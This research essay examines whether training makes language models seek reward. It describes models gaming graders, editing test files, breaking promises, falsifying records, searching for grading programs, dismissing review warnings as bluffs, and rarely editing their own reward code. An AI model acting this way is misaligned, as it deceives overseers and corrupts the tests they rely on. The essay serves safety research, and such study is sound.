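The researchers make two copies of a model. One copy trains on documents in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. The other copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then do ordinary coding tasks that mention neither preference. If each copy tends to use the marks the grader rewards in its training documents, the original model was sensitive to its grader.

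The documents describe only what each authority wants. They leave out how AI models respond, because a model might imitate behaviour it had read about. There are about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens, for each authority.

The test uses a second authority because an earlier version with only one failed. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that serves its users might adopt whatever the grader rewards because it assumes that users want it too. It can't make that assumption if the documents say that users want the opposite.

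Take one feature of the code, such as double quotation marks. Let $p$ be the share of programs with this feature from the copy that believes the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't. Let $q$ be the share from the copy that believes the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln \frac{p}{1-p} - \ln \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader. If one copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the other in 30%, the odds are 4 and about 0.43, and the gap is $\ln(4/0.43)$, or about 2.2.

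Log-odds are useful because some features are already nearly universal. A rate of 95% can rise by only five points, but a rise from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by more than five, while a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5. The researchers add one imaginary program with the feature and one without it to the count, which avoids infinite values when every program has the feature or none does.

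The tests used three coding choices with no right answer: which type of quotation mark to use, whether to build lists in a compact or a longer way, and whether code catches errors or stops at them. The authorities were the grader, OpenAI's leadership, the worldwide community of users, and an invented EU law, included as a control that should matter little.

### A check on models with planted aims

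To check that the method did not report loyalty to the grader in every model, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for one authority and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing this authority looked like its own aim, and trained it on the result.

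On short Python problems, the method identified the planted aim in all three versions. When the researchers set the grader's preferences against those of users, the two copies of the grader-pleasing version differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used compact lists. On the other three sets of coding tasks, nearly all the gaps, averaged over the three features, were also in the correct direction.

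The results were weakest for the version trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader against users on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training had instilled the aim of pleasing users less well than the other two aims. This version did side with users more than the original model did.

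That explanation is plausible, but it limits what the measure can be used for. A positive gap in an unfamiliar model might arise because the documents about graders are more convincing than those about users. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence, since the documents are the same for both versions. The planted aims also came from a small amount of fine-tuning and may be shallower than any aims that long reinforcement learning produces.

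Chance differences between training runs seem to matter less. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning run five times with different samples of documents, the final rates were between 82% and 86%. This range probably understates the chance variation, because any two samples shared more than four-fifths of their documents.

### Four checkpoints of o3

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 for capabilities with a long period of reinforcement learning before giving it any safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from that period. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

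Whenever the grader was one of the two authorities, the average gap in its favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. For pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

The comparison alone is not decisive, because later checkpoints could be better at recalling the documents. Better recall would widen any preference the model already had, but it would not create one in a model that was indifferent between users and leadership. The researchers therefore examined several other explanations separately, including better learning from the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

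The rise was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and on a standard set of programming exercises. On the last two, the model may have recalled the documents less often or sought reward less to begin with.

Because quotation marks are a trivial matter, the researchers also tested honesty. In their promise task, a model needs administrator rights to edit a file, and it can get them only by promising a supervisor that it will never use the editing tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish it. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with log-odds gaps calculated from the rates.

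| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing increased the odds of a broken promise about twofold in the early checkpoint and almost 70-fold in the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, but learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, and that copy mostly kept its word. In that condition OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the job done at any cost, so even the copy that mostly kept its word was doing what the grader rewards rather than what the company wanted.

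When a model had to choose between reporting figures honestly and falsifying them to avoid penalties, the late checkpoint's behaviour again depended on what it believed about the grader much more than the early checkpoint's did.

These results come from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. They describe o3 before safety training, not the version that the public used. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the training failed to instill the beliefs. More capable models might also notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

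### Models that had learned to cheat

Some models cheat only through a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, while others might cheat because they pursue whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart using two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. The reward depended on whether a program passed unit tests, and both models had learned to pass by editing the test files.

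On short Python problems, the difference in list style, averaged over the three pairings with the grader, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

A habit of editing test files would not make a model write its lists differently when it is told that the grader has a new preference. The documents also never mentioned test files. The result is therefore good evidence that gpt-oss-120b learned something more general than that habit.

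The evidence for Kimi is weaker. Its increase was small, and some of its gaps on the promise task favoured the other authority. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company. Redwood Research also had the impression during training that gpt-oss-120b developed reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with the measurements.

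Learning to cheat may also affect behaviour outside the tasks where cheating was rewarded. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models rewarded for cheating became more likely to misbehave in situations unlike their training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody rewarded the wider misbehaviour. Developers can reduce it through inoculation prompting, which means permitting or requesting the cheating in the training prompt. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy and cite later work in which the misbehaviour persisted but appeared only in certain contexts.

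The o3 checkpoints do not fit this pattern. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 after its capabilities training and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. This is compatible with MacDiarmid and colleagues' results, because o3 had rarely succeeded at cheating during that training. But the two findings suggest that a model can become very sensitive to its grader without becoming generally malicious, and that tests for malice would miss the change.

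In one case at Anthropic, cheating spread between similar tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes training tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no password. Models could earn reward by guessing common passwords, or sometimes by creating new access keys. Anthropic then built test environments without this flaw. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess passwords in every run, and in about 20% of runs it attempted something more serious.

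Every other released Claude model in the comparison also guessed passwords in every run, so the flawed tasks in this one training run can't fully explain the behavior. Guessing a password when a task seems to require one may also be a habit that involves no thought of reward. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or left room for it, and temporarily removed those environments from future training.

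### What models write about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a task describes. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. The term applies whether the model is in training, under evaluation or in use by a customer, and even if it is wrong about the tests. Such reasoning may be harmless, since a careful programmer would also consider how someone will check the code.

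Over the same stretch of o3's training, metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also rose in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend.

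The model also acted on such thoughts. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late checkpoint reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of attempts. The checkpoints took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of attempts, so reading the reasoning alone would have missed some cases. In up to a third of attempts, the checkpoints searched for the grading program or opened it.

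OpenAI's later safety training had very different effects across tests. In a task about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming changed little, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a quiz where the model learned that a high score would block its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

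The improvement on the records task might mean that o3 had come to value honest records, that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders, or that it had learned that graders penalise falsified records. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had not found a way to distinguish the first two possibilities. One would expect the third from the late checkpoint, which became far more honest as soon as it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

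Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The samples came from different models, so the rates are not comparable.

A forum post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, gives a reason to expect such a difference between training and use. It distinguishes reflexes left by training on reward from a flexible pursuit of reward. When a user tells Claude Opus that they dislike a certain showy way of reporting success, it will readily agree, then keep reporting success that way. A model that wanted to satisfy the user, or a judge standing in for the user, should change its behaviour when told this.

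In the comments, one of the researchers behind the o3 experiments cited the contrastive results as evidence of flexible reward-seeking. The post's author replied that they already accepted that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, and that the post was about how this varies with context. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model could pursue reward flexibly in tasks that resemble its training and rely on old habits elsewhere. Another commenter suggested that graders with many criteria leave a model less to exploit, so the easiest way to score well is to do what the user wants.

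### Wanting reward and using it

Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that pursues high scores for their own sake and a schemer that pursues them only to protect some other goal. The two behave alike whenever a grader is present, so tests that use contrastive beliefs do not distinguish them.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post about the same o3 checkpoints, shows how difficult the separation is. The model is told to give an even number, but the prompt also includes data suggesting that a grader rewards odd numbers. The late checkpoint followed this hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did.

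The late checkpoint also followed the hint when the hint was written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which the model decoded by reasoning alone. It sometimes followed the hint even after an emphatic statement that doing so would be misaligned. When the prompt warned that people would review the reasoning behind any odd number, the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

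One reader of the post thought this behaviour suggested a model that wants reward in the current episode, because a schemer would avoid an obvious trick that would reveal its misalignment and invite correction. The post's author disagreed and concluded that "we can't tell what it is". The model often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted it to be cunning. It had also had no safety training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. A schemer might even expect its developers to release it despite such minor misbehaviour.

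That conclusion seems right. The author doubted that o3 was pursuing any coherent long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough for long tasks. This is a reason to worry less about o3, but it doesn't let us tell the two kinds of reward-seeker apart in a stronger model.

### Grader awareness in the network's activity

If models can think about graders without writing it down, researchers have to look at their activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed awareness of grading in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, even when neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading.

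Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into a written description of what they represent. For each coding episode, Anthropic applied the tool at 50 random points in the model's text. Another model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader, and whether this awareness was passive or aimed at exploiting the grader.

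Passive awareness was more common than the exploitative kind, which occurred almost only in model-graded environments that Anthropic had already classified as easy to exploit. Both kinds became more common in these environments as training went on. In a separate example, Mythos 5 found a task's finished solution in the project's history and used it. In its written reasoning, it presented the choice as ordinary engineering, but the tool's output described reasoning that had to look like good practice and not just "matching the grader".

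The tool's output can include made-up details, so Anthropic checked it with a simpler method. The researchers measured the difference in activations between the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" and versions that added a training episode or a judge. Episodes in which the tool had found grader awareness also showed more of this difference.

Anthropic then pushed the activations in the opposite direction while the model worked, to suppress its representation of a grader. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its good conduct or declared that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour in these environments also fell. Like the contrastive documents, this is an intervention, so it shows that the representation had a causal effect on what the model did.

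Suppressing grader awareness mostly changed how the model presented its solutions. Their content changed little, and Anthropic saw no serious rise in misalignment. It also found little grader awareness in records of the model's use inside the company. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the showy habits became less common but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must have other causes too. Anthropic ran these analyses on a different version of the model, which may not match the one it released.

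Anthropic measured grader awareness in Mythos 5.1's written reasoning. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model already mentioned a grader in most of the long coding episodes whose prompts did not mention one, and the rate changed little after that. Reward-seeking thoughts therefore need not build up during this stage the way they did in o3. In environments for alignment and related traits, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. This is more reassuring, but Anthropic notes that awareness matters more in these environments because it could undermine oversight.

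A model can think about a grader often and still rarely succeed at cheating. On a large family of coding environments, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models, though attempts to cheat were far more common than successes.

### Rewriting the reward code

None of this evidence shows a model taking control of its reward signal. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested for that in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious specification gaming, beginning with flattery. When they then gave the model the chance to edit the code that computed its own reward, it did so in about 8 of 33,000 trials.

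Turner reads the result as support for his view, because the model almost never tampered even though the reward function was plainly broken. The result is good evidence that this model had no strong desire for reward, but weaker evidence about models in general, because the experiment used a model from 2024 and ended before tampering could be reinforced.

A rate of one in 4,000 is low for a released model, but not necessarily for training. A run with a million similar episodes would contain about 240 successful edits, and a policy-gradient update would strengthen whatever led to each of them. Whether tampering then became common would depend on how much more reward it earned than doing the task, and on whether the model got better at the task first. Africa and Ting's experiment with self-grading models shows how completely a tampered reward can dominate training when tampering only requires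 writing a number.

### Turner's criterion

A single system would have to meet all three of Turner's conditions to refute his prediction that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser. The table compares the evidence with each condition.

| Evidence | Gives up the task for reward over 70% of the time | Comes from ordinary training | Tries to influence the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
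| Late o3 checkpoint | Not shown | Yes | Reads the grader; no reported changes to it |
| Redwood Research's cheating models | Not measured | Arguably | Yes, by editing tests |
| Model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No | No | Rarely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |

The late o3 checkpoint comes close to what Turner describes in some respects. It broke its promise 87% of the time, which is above Turner's threshold, but it did so to finish the programming task, so it never had to give up the task for reward. The odd-number test is closer to the choice Turner describes, because the model has to disobey the request to satisfy the grader. But that is one artificial setting, and across Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, only about 40% of final actions were aimed at the grader.

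The o3 model meets the condition about ordinary training more clearly than it meets the others. OpenAI was training it for capabilities, and the invented documents contained no examples of models chasing reward. But the fine-tuning that implanted the beliefs altered the model, and Højmark and colleagues did not check broadly for side effects.

Redwood Research's models are the best candidates for the condition about the reward signal. The test files decided whether a program earned reward, so a model that edited them was changing the process that computed its reward. By the definitions in the tampering literature, editing the tests goes beyond specification gaming, but hard-coding the answers they expect does not. Turner could still argue that a model may edit a test to make it pass, without pursuing the reward that follows. The training also made this kind of cheating easy and rewarded it,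 so people could disagree about whether the behavior was spontaneous.

The evidence so far therefore doesn't refute Turner's prediction. It does count against a stronger view that some readers took from his 2022 essay, that reward would matter little to trained models. Training made o3 more sensitive to its grader, and this sensitivity affected whether it told the truth.

Refuting Turner's second prediction would require stronger evidence. Researchers would have to show that a reward optimiser emerges even in a model that has never read about AI, or show in some other way that the model is not imitating stories about misaligned AI. All the models in these tests learned from text that discusses reward and AI, so the tests cannot settle whether a reward optimiser would emerge without such imitation.

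Researchers could test the missing part of the criterion more directly by giving two copies of a model contrasting beliefs about training. Each copy would have an unfinished task and a file of scores it could change. One would have learned from documents that training uses the file, and the other that training ignores it. If only the first copy abandoned the task to edit the scores, and did so in many different settings, habit would be a poor explanation. The test would still not show whether the model wanted the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.
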